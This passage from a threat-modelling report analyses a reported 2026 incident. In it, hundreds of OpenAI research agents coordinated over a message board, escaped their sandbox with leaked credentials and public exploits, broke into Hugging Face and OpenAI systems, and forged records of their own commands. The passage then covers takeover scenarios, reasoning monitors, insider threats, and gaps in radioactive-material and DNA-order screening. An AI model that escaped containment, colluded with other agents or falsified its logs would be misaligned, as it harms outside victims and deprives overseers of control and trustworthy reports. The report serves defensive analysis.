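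Willison's timeline says the outside application had a weak key, while OpenAI's report says it required no authentication. Either would be an ordinary weakness.

### Removing one step at a time

OpenAI's repair in early July removed the shared login and blocked the flaw that had made the agents administrators. This unintentionally tested whether the agents still needed those weaknesses. In the investigators' data, the first new runs began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and OpenAI's log shows agents on the internet about three hours later. Both weaknesses had mattered in June, but by July the agents no longer needed either.

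An attacker may have several ways to complete one stage of an attack. If agents have three possible ways out of a sandbox and an independent 50 per cent chance of finding each, they will escape 87.5 per cent of the time. Closing one of the three lowers that only to 75 per cent. A defender therefore does better to remove whatever all three depend on, such as a server that can fetch files from the internet on an agent's behalf.

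Similarly, if the dataset with the 14 leaked credentials had been private, the agents would probably have found others. One agent had used a publicly exposed Hugging Face credential on 13 May, and other agents had found six on 26 May. Automatically cancelling every publicly exposed credential would have been much more effective than making the dataset private. The agents also tried to open their own accounts, but OpenAI saw no sign that they succeeded.

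The outside application helped the agents because their direct route to Hugging Face was blocked and Artifactory allowed only limited kinds of request. But they also had a leaked login for an account on another company's storage service, and in May they had built relays on Hugging Face itself. Without the application, they would probably have lost some time.

Hugging Face's limits on access worked at one point in the attack. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI also offers to the public, got a temporary credential from a Hugging Face worker machine. The credential let the agent read information about that machine, but Hugging Face's systems refused its requests for wider lists and secrets. The company had not applied least privilege everywhere, though, and the agents had enough time and numbers to find a gap. Another agent found a credential that let it reach about 54 destinations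 on the company's network.

It is less clear whether one agent could have done all this alone. One agent, known as 38148c, found the user credentials and designed the first malicious dataset. But it was apparently looking for credentials because another agent had asked for them, and a third agent was the first to run commands on a worker. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones in its wider cheating projects that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

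The agents also attacked OpenAI's own systems, which OpenAI treats as a separate chain of events. On 19 July they took control of a machine through a recent but public flaw in Linux, and only had to download and adapt an exploit to do it. Agents running a different experimental model regained administrator access using key material that earlier agents had left where anyone on the server could read it. The agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Threat models should count removing what an intruder leaves behind, such as this key material, as a defence against later intruders.

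### The warnings people missed

Some of OpenAI's staff knew about the agents' behaviour weeks before the attack. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and some agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected something scanning the research network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that responders traced the scanning to agents using a message board to move through the network. The on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop.

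After the July outage, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered, so they treated the problem as a break-in on one server and repaired that server. If the earlier observations had reached them, they might have asked why separate agents could communicate at all.

Stopping the test on 27 June would probably not have been enough by itself, because OpenAI did pause its cyber tests in July and the agents broke out again after it restarted them. The restart is the only step whose removal would certainly have prevented this attack. A later restart might have led to a similar attack unless OpenAI had properly isolated the agents by then.

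The evidence of slow alerts at Hugging Face is indirect. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company promises that a serious alert will now reach a responder "in minutes, any day of the week". This suggests that alerts had been slower, particularly at weekends, but the disclosure doesn't give the length of the delay. About eight hours passed between the agents' first command on a worker and their first administrator-level view of a cluster, so a responder who acted that Saturday evening could have prevented much of what followed.

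Hugging Face was also lucky that a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at once at about 01:30 on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process killed them, but don't know what it was. Activity had already fallen sharply when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, so the actual damage is a poor guide to how much damage a slow response would usually allow.

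IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) treats these human failures as central to the breach. This persuasively explains the timing of the attack, but not how the agents found new flaws so quickly. A company with slow procedures but weaker agents would probably have had nothing worse than an overloaded server.

### How new was the attack?

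The best-known sceptical reading is SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, a diary for network defenders. It says, "The techniques were mundane; the autonomy was not." Any defender would recognise the combination of leaked credentials and zero-days. The new part, according to the diary, was that an AI had put them together without supervision. A security expert in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* similarly thought that the attack had industrialised a familiar chain rather than introducing a new one.

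The diary also advised readers to treat OpenAI's story as marketing until somebody corroborated it, because the story advertised how powerful the company's models were. That was sensible when the only sources were the two companies' announcements in July. The METR and Redwood investigation has since confirmed the agents' behaviour from their own messages and reasoning. It also showed that 700 agents divided up the intrusion among themselves, which was information the diary lacked. "Mundane" fairly describes most rows in the table, but not this coordination.

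The diary's point about safeguards still holds. OpenAI ran the test without the protections its customers' models have. In later experiments, it found that the instructions and tools it uses in its products could make models more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. This result is more reassuring about an ordinary customer's coding assistant than about criminals, who could run a capable model without such protections.

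OpenAI presents the incident as a turning point and has called it a "warning shot". In its report, OpenAI describes "the first known case of an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization" and warns companies to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction. Yet its advice is close to that of SANS. OpenAI concedes in the report that groups of agents do not change the basic rules of intrusion, and that least privilege, isolation and strong authentication are as important as ever.

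OpenAI's report says the agents showed they could attack "hardened production environments", a description that deserves more doubt. Hugging Face ran untrusted datasets on machines from which an intruder could reach credentials for much of the company. The attack shows what agents can do to a real and competent company, but it is weaker evidence about a target that has already fixed such ordinary weaknesses.

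Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, draws a much more alarming conclusion in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), writing that the attack feels "more than 50% of the way" to a complete takeover by AI. This is a personal opinion, not a finding of the investigation, and the 50% is not a probability. Cotra is comparing the attack with cases from six months earlier, in which a single agent might edit a test to make it pass. The Hugging Face agents were far more numerous, cooperated, pursued longer projects and tried to hide their cheating.

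Cotra argues that another jump of this size could lead agents to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, and expects them to be capable of this within about six months. The hidden agents could then tamper with the company's monitoring and recruit newer models. As the company handed over more of its work, they could come to control it. Eventually, governments and armies might depend on the same systems.

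Readers of the essay asked how a takeover would happen. One listed routes such as new weapons, a biological attack and a sudden robot coup, and doubted that most of them would be possible within six months. Another replied that Cotra was probably forecasting only the first step, the hidden operation.

The July attack covered one of the four stages of a catastrophe, access, and part of another, resources. The agents gathered credentials and computing power, but they did no large-scale harm and Hugging Face shut them out within days. "More than halfway" is therefore a plausible description of how willing the agents were to cooperate and deceive, but not of the distance to a takeover. Cotra's argument for the later stages depends mainly on institutions handing over control, as in Christiano's scenario, and the attack offers little evidence about whether they would.

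Schneier is more interested in who should be held responsible for the attack. He asks why the authorities have not charged OpenAI under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and compares the case with the Morris worm, another experiment that got out of control. He adds that if the model had been Chinese, the intrusion would have become an international crisis. A commenter on his post replied that prosecutors had proved intent in the Morris case, whereas OpenAI's conduct looked more like recklessness.

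### What the investigators could not check

The METR and Redwood team spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the evidence dates from 7 July or later. The team's brief also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the damage and the company's response. The account of what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI, so those rows of the table are less certain than the rows about the agents.

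There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model used by roughly 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. These assistants made errors that the team did not notice for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. Wijk and colleagues found no case of the assistants lying, but could not rule it out.

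At least 96 of the records, or about 7 per cent, contained false entries in which the agents had made it look as though they had run a different command. Every example the team found was a small and obvious test, and a more skilful forgery would have been harder to notice.

OpenAI could remove confidential information from the investigators' report, but the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. They admit that they considered whether harsh criticism might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their editorial choices, but they stand by their conclusions.

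### What changed afterwards

Hugging Face closed the two flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and tightened the rules on what could run in its clusters. When it used AI to investigate the attack, the commercial models it tried first refused to analyse the logs because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender studying attack commands from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers, and finished in hours a job that would usually take days. It now advises other defenders to have such a model ready in advance.

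OpenAI blocked ExploitGym altogether on 20 July and removed Artifactory from the environment where its research agents run. On 25 July it stopped all use of the experimental model behind most of the attack. It has also put risky agents behind two independent layers of network isolation, so that a flaw in one should not be enough to let them out, and is building tools that use its own models to keep looking for gaps in these defences.

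OpenAI now expects staff to pause a test if a monitor reports a serious problem and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This may be the most important change. On 27 June the test continued because nobody saw a strong enough reason to stop it, but under the new rule staff must justify continuing. OpenAI is also deciding in advance which teams must take part in a response and who has the authority to shut down a test.

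A less familiar measure is to have AI monitors read the reasoning that agents write as they work. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but it made that estimate already knowing what to look for. The estimate also depends on agents writing down their plans openly. The agents in July did so even while falsifying records of their actions, apparently because they did not expect the scorer to read their reasoning.

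## Insider access and gaps in purchasing controls

OpenAI's agents began their attack as insiders, using a login the company had given them. Breach statistics are a poor guide to insiders, whom Verizon leaves out of its figures for how breaches begin. The statistics are even less useful for gaps in purchasing controls, because a supplier that sells something dangerous to the wrong customer usually hasn't lost any data.

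### Theft and sabotage by insiders

The best-known review of insider cases, Bunn and Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), comes from nuclear security. It reports that insiders committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. In the remaining cases, somebody took material in bulk without anyone noticing it was missing. Bunn and Sagan infer that insiders took that too. Their inference is reasonable because an outsider who gets past armed guards usually leaves signs.

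The finding is consistent with each nuclear worker being very unlikely to steal. Suppose a site has 1,000 employees, each with a one-in-100,000 chance of stealing material in a given year. Guards and fences keep the yearly chance of a theft by outsiders down to one in 10,000. Insiders then cause about 99 per cent of thefts, although almost none of them ever steal. Their share is high partly because the guards keep outsiders out. Extra guards would barely change the total risk, while cutting the number of people with access from 1,000 to 100 would reduce it by about nine-tenths.

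Insiders have also sabotaged nuclear plants, in one case by setting off explosives on a reactor's steel pressure vessel. Bunn and Sagan think many such incidents were meant to send a message to management, not to spread radioactivity. These insiders had enough access to do great harm but apparently did not want to. A threat model should therefore estimate access and intent separately, because a site can go decades without a disaster even when many people have the access to cause one.

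In the guide, Bunn and Sagan mostly warn managers against mistaken assumptions, including that background checks will solve the problem, that colleagues will correctly read warning signs, and that insiders never conspire.

The case closest to a biological catastrophe is the anthrax letters of 2001. *A Worst Practices Guide to Preventing Leaks, Attacks, Theft, and Sabotage* (Bunn and Sagan, 2018) lists them among the case studies in a related book. Somebody posted anthrax spores to journalists and two US senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. In 2010 the FBI closed its investigation and concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland, had acted alone. Ivins had died by suicide in 2008, before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the evidence.

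In 2011, a US National Academy of Sciences committee that reviewed the FBI's laboratory work concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores had come from. Some of Ivins's former colleagues also doubted that one person could have prepared them in the laboratory unnoticed. But the spores belonged to a strain used in laboratory research, so an insider is a likely source even if the FBI named the wrong one. The case is good evidence that laboratory staff could carry out a deadly attack without any novel capability, but a threat model should not treat Ivins's guilt as proved.

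### Workers hired under false names

Some insiders are hostile before they are hired. North Korea's government has placed IT workers in remote jobs at foreign companies under false or stolen identities, and the workers' wages help fund the state. In one case, an Arizona woman kept the employers' laptops at her home so the workers appeared to be in the United States. According to US prosecutors, the scheme reached 309 American companies, brought in more than $17 million and ran for about three years before the authorities stopped it. A court sent her to prison in 2025.

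This is a procurement gap as well as an insider problem, because the companies failed to check whose labour they were buying. Most of these workers seem to have mainly wanted the salary, but a spy or saboteur could use the same access. North Korea can place only as many workers as it can train. An AI that could hold down a remote job would remove that limit, but the employer's weakness would be the same, and the remedy would still be to meet new staff in person and confirm who they are.

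### Theft from AI developers

In 2024, researchers at RAND, an American research institute, listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The list includes exploiting unknown software flaws, but also bribery, blackmail, using stolen credentials and getting an accomplice hired. It covers possible attacks and doesn't show how often they happen. It also predates the break-in at OpenAI by the company's own AI agents, so an up-to-date list would have to include theft by a developer's own AI systems.

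The best-documented theft from an AI developer was much simpler than most of the attacks on RAND's list. Between 2022 and 2023 Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account while secretly working with two companies in China. Prosecutors said a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at a Google building to make Ding appear to be at work. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

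Ding's job gave him access to the files, so he did not need to exploit a flaw in Google's software to steal them. The files described how Google trains models but did not contain model weights. Weights should be easier to protect, because fewer people need them and they take up far more space than documents. If a developer lets only 10 gigabytes a day leave the servers that hold a one-terabyte model, a thief would need 100 days to copy it over the network. Such a limit slows even a very capable thief, unless the thief can compress the weights or carry them out on a disk.

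A developer's contractors and suppliers can also be insiders. They are easy to forget in a threat model, even though they were involved in many of the breaches Verizon counted.

### How far an AI agent resembles an insider

An AI agent with broad permissions is much like a trusted employee. It uses valid credentials and works in the systems an intruder would most want to reach, so alarms designed to detect break-ins may not go off when it does something harmful. Like a careless employee, it can also cause harm by misunderstanding an instruction. The principle of least privilege, which limits access to what the work requires, applies in the same way to both.

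The comparison is less helpful for other controls:

| Control | Human employee | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Checks before work starts | References and criminal records, which miss first offences | Thousands of simulated tasks, which the model may recognise as tests |
| Threat of dismissal or prison | Deters many people | Nobody should rely on it |
| Approval by a second party | Works well if the two are independent | Works poorly if both are copies of one model |
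| Recording every action | Expensive and intrusive | Cheap, provided the agent can't alter the records |
| Winning over an insider | Takes time, and the target may report it | May take only a hidden instruction in a web page or email |

Approval by a second party deserves the most attention, because banks and nuclear sites depend on it. If two people each have an independent one-in-100 chance of approving something dangerous, the chance that both approve it is one in 10,000. Two copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistake or fall for the same trick, so the chance that both approve it could be close to one in 100. A human or a very different model is a better second approver.

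Employers also tend to assume that staff are unlikely to conspire, because each person approached might go to the police. After the attack on Hugging Face, threat modelers should not assume the same of agents that can exchange messages.

### Undercover purchases of radioactive material

In the United States, anyone who wants to buy certain radioactive materials needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or a state. The materials have legitimate uses, such as sterilising equipment and treating patients, but someone could also put them in a dirty bomb, which spreads radiation with ordinary explosives. The rules sort quantities into five categories, with category 1 the most dangerous. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has repeatedly tested the system by posing as a buyer.

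In the 2007 test, investigators duplicated a licence and got two suppliers to agree to ship material to a company that existed only on paper. Nobody checked the company or the licence. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Dirty-bomb material bought in GAO sting*, Norm Coleman, a Republican senator, complained that the NRC "still has this good-faith assumption".

The regulator had become harder to fool by 2016. GAO's *Nuclear Security* describes how investigators applied for licences through three invented companies. Controls worked in two cases, but the third company received a licence. The investigators altered it and ordered a category 3 quantity from each of two sellers. Together the orders came to a more dangerous category 2 quantity, which should have triggered stricter security. The sellers did not have to confirm a category 3 licence with the regulator.

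White (2016), a health physicist at the NRC, stressed that the investigators had succeeded "in only one case". They made three attempts, which is too few to give a reliable success rate, but a real buyer could have stopped after the first licence. White also confirmed that the orders could have brought in twice the authorised quantity.

The NRC reports that in the next test, from 2020, investigators set up five shell companies in four states, with websites but no premises, and used counterfeit licences instead of trying to get genuine ones. Two American vendors sold them category 3 material. Physics Today's *Government sting acquires dirty bomb materials* puts a category 3 quantity at less than ten times the amount needed to cause permanent injury. GAO concluded that the NRC's system for checking licences was inadequate and recommended security features to make licences harder to forge.

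Better checks on applicants had made sellers the easier target. Forgery-resistant licences would help, though AI tools that produce convincing documents could reduce the benefit. Requiring every seller to confirm the licence with its issuer would be safer, since the regulator would have no record of even a perfect forgery. A dirty bomb would be far less severe than a global catastrophe, so these tests matter mainly as evidence of how institutions check buyers.

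### DNA orders that nobody questioned

Laboratories routinely order synthetic DNA online, and suppliers can screen both the sequence and the customer before shipping it. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described a test of these checks to the US Senate in *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences* (2024). He reports that his team, with FBI approval, ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers. The buyer used a pseudonym, had no connection with influenza research and claimed to work for an organisation that does no laboratory experiments. Thirty-six of the suppliers shipped DNA.

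Companies that had promised to screen orders did little better than the rest. Genetic Literacy Project's *The Spanish flu killed 50 million people* (2024) reports that 12 of 13 members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, the industry's screening group, shipped the fragments to an office without laboratory space. Only one company noticed a hazard and asked for proof of safety approval.

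All of this was legal. US rules restricted the complete virus but not its DNA in pieces, and each supplier saw only its own order. Esvelt mainly blames the lack of rules, because the suppliers had nobody to tell them which researchers and projects were legitimate. The results are also dated, since the researchers' conclusion, quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *MIT researchers ordered and combined parts of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus*, refers to screening practices in October 2023.

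Later evidence points in the same direction but is hard to check. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), an essay from an American think tank, says that people hotly debated the method of a 2025 study that found inadequate screening, but that several unpublished studies support the overall finding. The writers helped with one of the unpublished studies and work for Sentinel Bio, which funds screening projects, so they are well informed but not neutral.

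Getting the DNA is also only one step towards a weapon. IFP describes a trial in which 153 people new to biology did eight weeks of laboratory work, some with help from AI chatbots. Mid-2025 chatbots did not substantially improve performance on the full set of tasks needed to make a virus, although participants with chatbots did better on 16 of 17 individual tasks. Supplier checks are still valuable because a supplier's mistake cannot be undone once the DNA has arrived, and the skills needed for later steps may become more common.

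### AI-redesigned toxins

Even a supplier that screens every order may be using software with an unknown flaw. Most screening software compares orders with known dangerous sequences. AI design tools can rewrite a protein's sequence in ways intended to preserve its shape and function.

According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, in 2023 the company's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, and the protein engineer Bruce Wittmann used a computer to generate thousands of variants of the toxin ricin. They tested the variants with two large DNA suppliers, whose filters did not detect them. They called the flaw a biological "zero day" and, as is done with zero days in software, kept it confidential while makers of screening software worked on a fix.

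In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science* in October 2025, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues describe how they tested and repaired the screening software. The full study covered about 76,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. An earlier version of the paper, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, shows that the repaired tools still missed an average of about 3 per cent of the variants that computer measures rated as most likely to work.

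Nobody made the toxins, so the study did not show that any of the variants would be poisonous. A later laboratory experiment with harmless stand-in proteins suggested that the design tools tested may not be able to change a protein enough to evade the repaired software without spoiling the protein's function.

In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) then tested whether the repair would still work if a buyer ordered redesigned sequences in pieces. They cut about 5,500 sequences into fragments and ran them through screening software from four providers. Two of the programs robustly detected fragments as short as 50 nucleotides, the units of DNA, without further changes. The third missed too many dangerous fragments and the fourth raised too many false alarms, but updated versions of both did better.

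The researchers scored each program with Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which penalises both kinds of error:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of dangerous and harmless sequences that the program classified correctly. FP is the number of false alarms, and FN is the number of dangerous sequences it missed. A perfect program scores 1, and guessing scores about 0. For 50-nucleotide fragments, the scores ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8, so a supplier's choice of software makes a considerable difference. On a test with equal numbers of dangerous and harmless sequences, a program would score 0.5 if it got 75 per cent of each right, and 0.8 if it got 90 per cent of each right.

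Some of the researchers work for companies that sell DNA or screening software, and they release the detailed data only on request because it might help an attacker. But Wittmann and colleagues openly acknowledge that the repair could become useless if AI tools learn to design working proteins with little resemblance to known ones, because comparing sequences would no longer be enough. Software that predicts what a sequence does might still catch such proteins, but none was ready for everyday use in July 2026.

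### Which gap matters more

While some sellers do not screen, an attacker has little reason to redesign a toxin. IFP makes this argument and says that hardening the software against AI is "not the most pressing problem today". For someone who picks a seller at random, the chance that an order gets through is:

1 − (share of sellers that screen × chance that screening catches the order)

Suppose a repair raises the chance of catching an order from 90 to 97 per cent.

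| Share of sellers that screen | Order gets through before the repair | Order gets through after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 51.5% |
| 80% | 28% | 22.4% |
| 100% | 10% | 3% |

The repair reduces the attacker's chance by about 6 per cent if only half of the sellers screen, and by 70 per cent if all of them do. The novel gap therefore matters more as institutions close the ordinary one.

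In one respect, the table overstates how well screening works. In the 2023 test, 12 of the 13 companies in the screening group shipped the DNA. If every seller in the world screened that badly, about 92 per cent of orders would still get through. So persuading more companies to screen is not enough unless somebody also tests their screening.

The table is also wrong for an attacker who knows which sellers do not screen and can order from one of them. IFP therefore opposes public lists of companies that screen. It compares DNA screening with LoJack, a hidden radio tracker for cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that adopted LoJack, even though fewer than 2 per cent of cars had it, because thieves could not tell which cars to avoid. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a professional thief steals many cars and is likely to steal one with a tracker eventually, whereas someone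 planning a biological attack may need only a few successful orders.

An attacker who fails can also try another seller, unless the first one reports the order. Let p be the chance that a single order gets through and r the chance that a blocked order leads to the attacker's arrest. For someone who never gives up:

chance of eventual success = p ÷ (1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))

If 80 per cent of sellers screen orders and screening catches 90 per cent of dangerous ones, the chance p that a dangerous order gets through is 28 per cent. An attacker who keeps ordering until caught eventually succeeds about 80 per cent of the time if one blocked order in ten leads to an arrest, but only 44 per cent of the time if half of blocked orders do. Reporting suspicious orders can therefore matter more than modestly improving the screening software.

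IFP built a more detailed model of the same kind and concluded that screening by a small minority of sellers achieves almost nothing. The benefit rises quickly once 50 to 60 per cent take part. IFP's target is 80 per cent, though it admits that nothing special happens at exactly that figure.

Most of the money should therefore go to closing ordinary gaps in purchasing controls for now, but work on AI-resistant screening can't wait until every seller takes part, because the software takes years to develop. Neither measure would stop an insider who already has a live pathogen. IFP considers access to live pathogens about as important as DNA orders, because modifying an existing microbe is far easier than building one from nothing.

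### Screening rules in late 2026

Private companies developed the first screening software for voluntary use in the mid-2000s, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). In April 2024, the US government made screening a condition of its research funding, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Funded researchers had to buy from suppliers that screened, but suppliers could simply declare that they did. A May 2025 executive order called for a new version of the framework.

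The White House issued that version on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the main requirements. People with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and the machines that make them from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, report suspicious orders and keep records for eight years. NIST will test both the screening software and the suppliers. Violators can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

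Independent testing addresses the failure of companies that already claimed to screen orders. Several experts still see gaps, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report on the policy. Esvelt worries that a buyer could spread orders for very short pieces of DNA across several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the rules for DNA-making machines don't cover the many already in use. Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomes the move to verification but doubts that NIST will get the money for so much work in so little time.

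The policy's largest gap is that it does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers that sell only to them have little reason to pay for screening, although the cost is falling. IFP cites a study in which checking a customer cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance, for orders that typically cost $70 to $210.

Two bipartisan bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, address mandatory screening, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to combine them into one law that covers every supplier. California's Assembly Bill 1864 sought similar requirements, but The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* warns that buyers could easily get around a patchwork of state laws. The industry largely favours regulation. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) announced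 an open letter calling for a federal law. The letter's signatories include leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

According to IFP, the European Union has included screening in its proposed Biotech Act, New Zealand has introduced legislation, and the United Kingdom has made mandatory screening a priority. China has about a third of the companies that make gene-length DNA, more than any other country, so rules in Europe and America would leave a large part of the market uncovered.

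US rules may nevertheless influence suppliers abroad. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign companies may adopt screening to keep their access to the American market. A German supplier told IFP that it had started using a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants.

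## Correcting for what incident records leave out

Nobody could have learned from an incident record about the 36 suppliers that shipped DNA to Esvelt's team. People who think past incidents are a poor guide object more broadly that an institution that sets its priorities by counting incidents assumes the count is nearly complete and future attackers will find attacks as difficult and expensive as past ones did. It also assumes that the worst possible event would already be in the record, and that little has changed since the data were collected. All of these assumptions are wrong to some degree, but a threat modeller can correct for them and still use the record.

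### Cases that nobody finds or reports

A record contains only the cases that somebody noticed and was willing to report. If every kind of attack were equally likely to enter the record, the totals would be too low but the shares would still be right. Simple attacks are probably easier to notice than clever ones, though, so each kind needs its own correction:

actual cases = recorded cases ÷ chance that a case enters the record

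Suppose a record contains 90 break-ins by ordinary methods and 10 by novel ones. If 60 per cent of ordinary cases and 10 per cent of novel cases enter the record, there were actually 150 ordinary break-ins and 100 novel ones. The novel share is then 40 per cent, not the 10 per cent in the record. Nobody knows what percentage of novel cases enter the record, so it makes sense to try several values. If 30 per cent do, the novel share is 18 per cent.

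Even an investigator with excellent logs can miss cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests that found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into outsiders' real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic came across a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

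The first search therefore found three of the four known cases in Anthropic's own logs. A company with poor logs, or a victim who sees only one end of an attack, would probably do worse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two models released in September raised its assessment of catastrophic risk due to misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", because recent incidents had made the company less certain. That adjustment is reasonable even though none of the incidents was a catastrophe.

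Investigators may also recognise AI-assisted attacks mainly when the attackers are careless. In May 2026, Google reported the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a working zero-day exploit, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular open-source system administration tool. The criminals planned to use it on many targets, but their own mistakes probably disrupted the plan.

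IANS Research's *Google Detects First AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit in Active Campaign* (2026) lists signs that AI had written the code, including comments that explained too much and an invented severity score. If the criminals had deleted the comments, their use of AI might have gone unnoticed. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, called the case "just the first tangible evidence that we can see". The exploit worked only for someone with valid credentials, so better password protection could have stopped the attack even while the flaw was unknown.

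### Attackers with human costs

The methods in breach records are mostly those that suited people with limited time who wanted to make money. A criminal has reason to attack when:

chance of success × gain > cost

Suppose that breaking into a small firm would earn a criminal $20,000 and that a new exploit has a 50 per cent chance of working. The attack is then worth $10,000 on average, before the cost of the exploit. If the exploit costs $100,000 to develop, nobody will build it for that firm alone, but if it costs $1,000, the attack is profitable. Incident records from the period when exploits cost $100,000 would contain hardly any such attacks, and small firms might wrongly conclude that they were too unimportant to be targets.

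Some published costs are already close to the lower figure. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, from November 2026, describes an automated system that validated 948 flaws in the Linux operating system and wrote fixes for them. Running the model cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. An attacker would already need to be able to run programs on a computer before using these flaws to take full control of it.

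Lee, in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports a similar price for attacks on the Firefox browser. GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, turned published fixes into working exploits for roughly $1,000 each. The experiment relied on the delay between when a browser's developers publish a fix in its source code and when users receive the update. During that time the flaw is public, but even a careful user cannot install the fix, so the browser's maker has to shorten the delay.

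AI has not necessarily made every step of an attack easier. A criminal still has to choose victims, turn access into money and avoid arrest. A threat modeller can therefore go through an attack route step by step, comparing the effort and money each step took in the past with what it would take using current AI. Past incidents are least reliable as a guide to the steps where these requirements have fallen most.

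### The rule of three

No breach in Verizon's records has caused a catastrophe on the scale of a civilisation. How reassuring this is depends on how many catastrophes could be expected if the danger were real. If each of n independent breaches has the same chance p of causing a catastrophe, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

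(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

If no catastrophe has occurred in a given number of breaches, the statistical rule of three puts the 95 per cent upper limit on the chance of catastrophe per breach at about three divided by that number. For 22,000 breaches, the limit is about 0.014 per cent, or one catastrophe in roughly 7,300 breaches. With 22,000 breaches a year, that would still permit about three catastrophes a year. Counting more breaches in the same year would not lower the annual limit, because the fall in the limit per breach would be offset by the larger number of breaches.

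A longer record helps. Verizon has published its report for 19 years. Nineteen years without a catastrophe lower the limit to 3 ÷ 19, or about 0.16 a year, roughly one every six years. The limit holds only if conditions, including attackers' abilities, stay the same during those years and afterwards.

The breaches are not fully independent either. The many victims of the Oracle campaign, for example, shared one flaw, so they are closer to a single case. Human extinction would also leave nobody to compile the record, so any civilisation that checks its own history will find that it has survived, however much danger it was in. Philosophers disagree about how far this weakens the evidence.

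A rate of 0.16 a year is the highest that the record doesn't comfortably rule out, and it shouldn't be treated as an estimate. There are good reasons outside the record to expect a much lower rate, such as the difficulty of causing harm at scale and then keeping control. The rule of three also gives the same limit for every disaster that has never happened, including absurd ones, so anyone who wants money to prevent a particular catastrophe still has to explain how it could occur.

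### Heavy-tailed losses

Losses are heavy-tailed when a few extreme events carry most of the harm. People's heights are not like this, since the tallest person in a city is only slightly taller than the second tallest. In 2010, Thomas Maillart and Didier Sornette, researchers at ETH Zurich, studied how many personal records organisations lost in each data breach. Among large breaches, they found that:

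chance of losing more than V records ∝ V^−0.7

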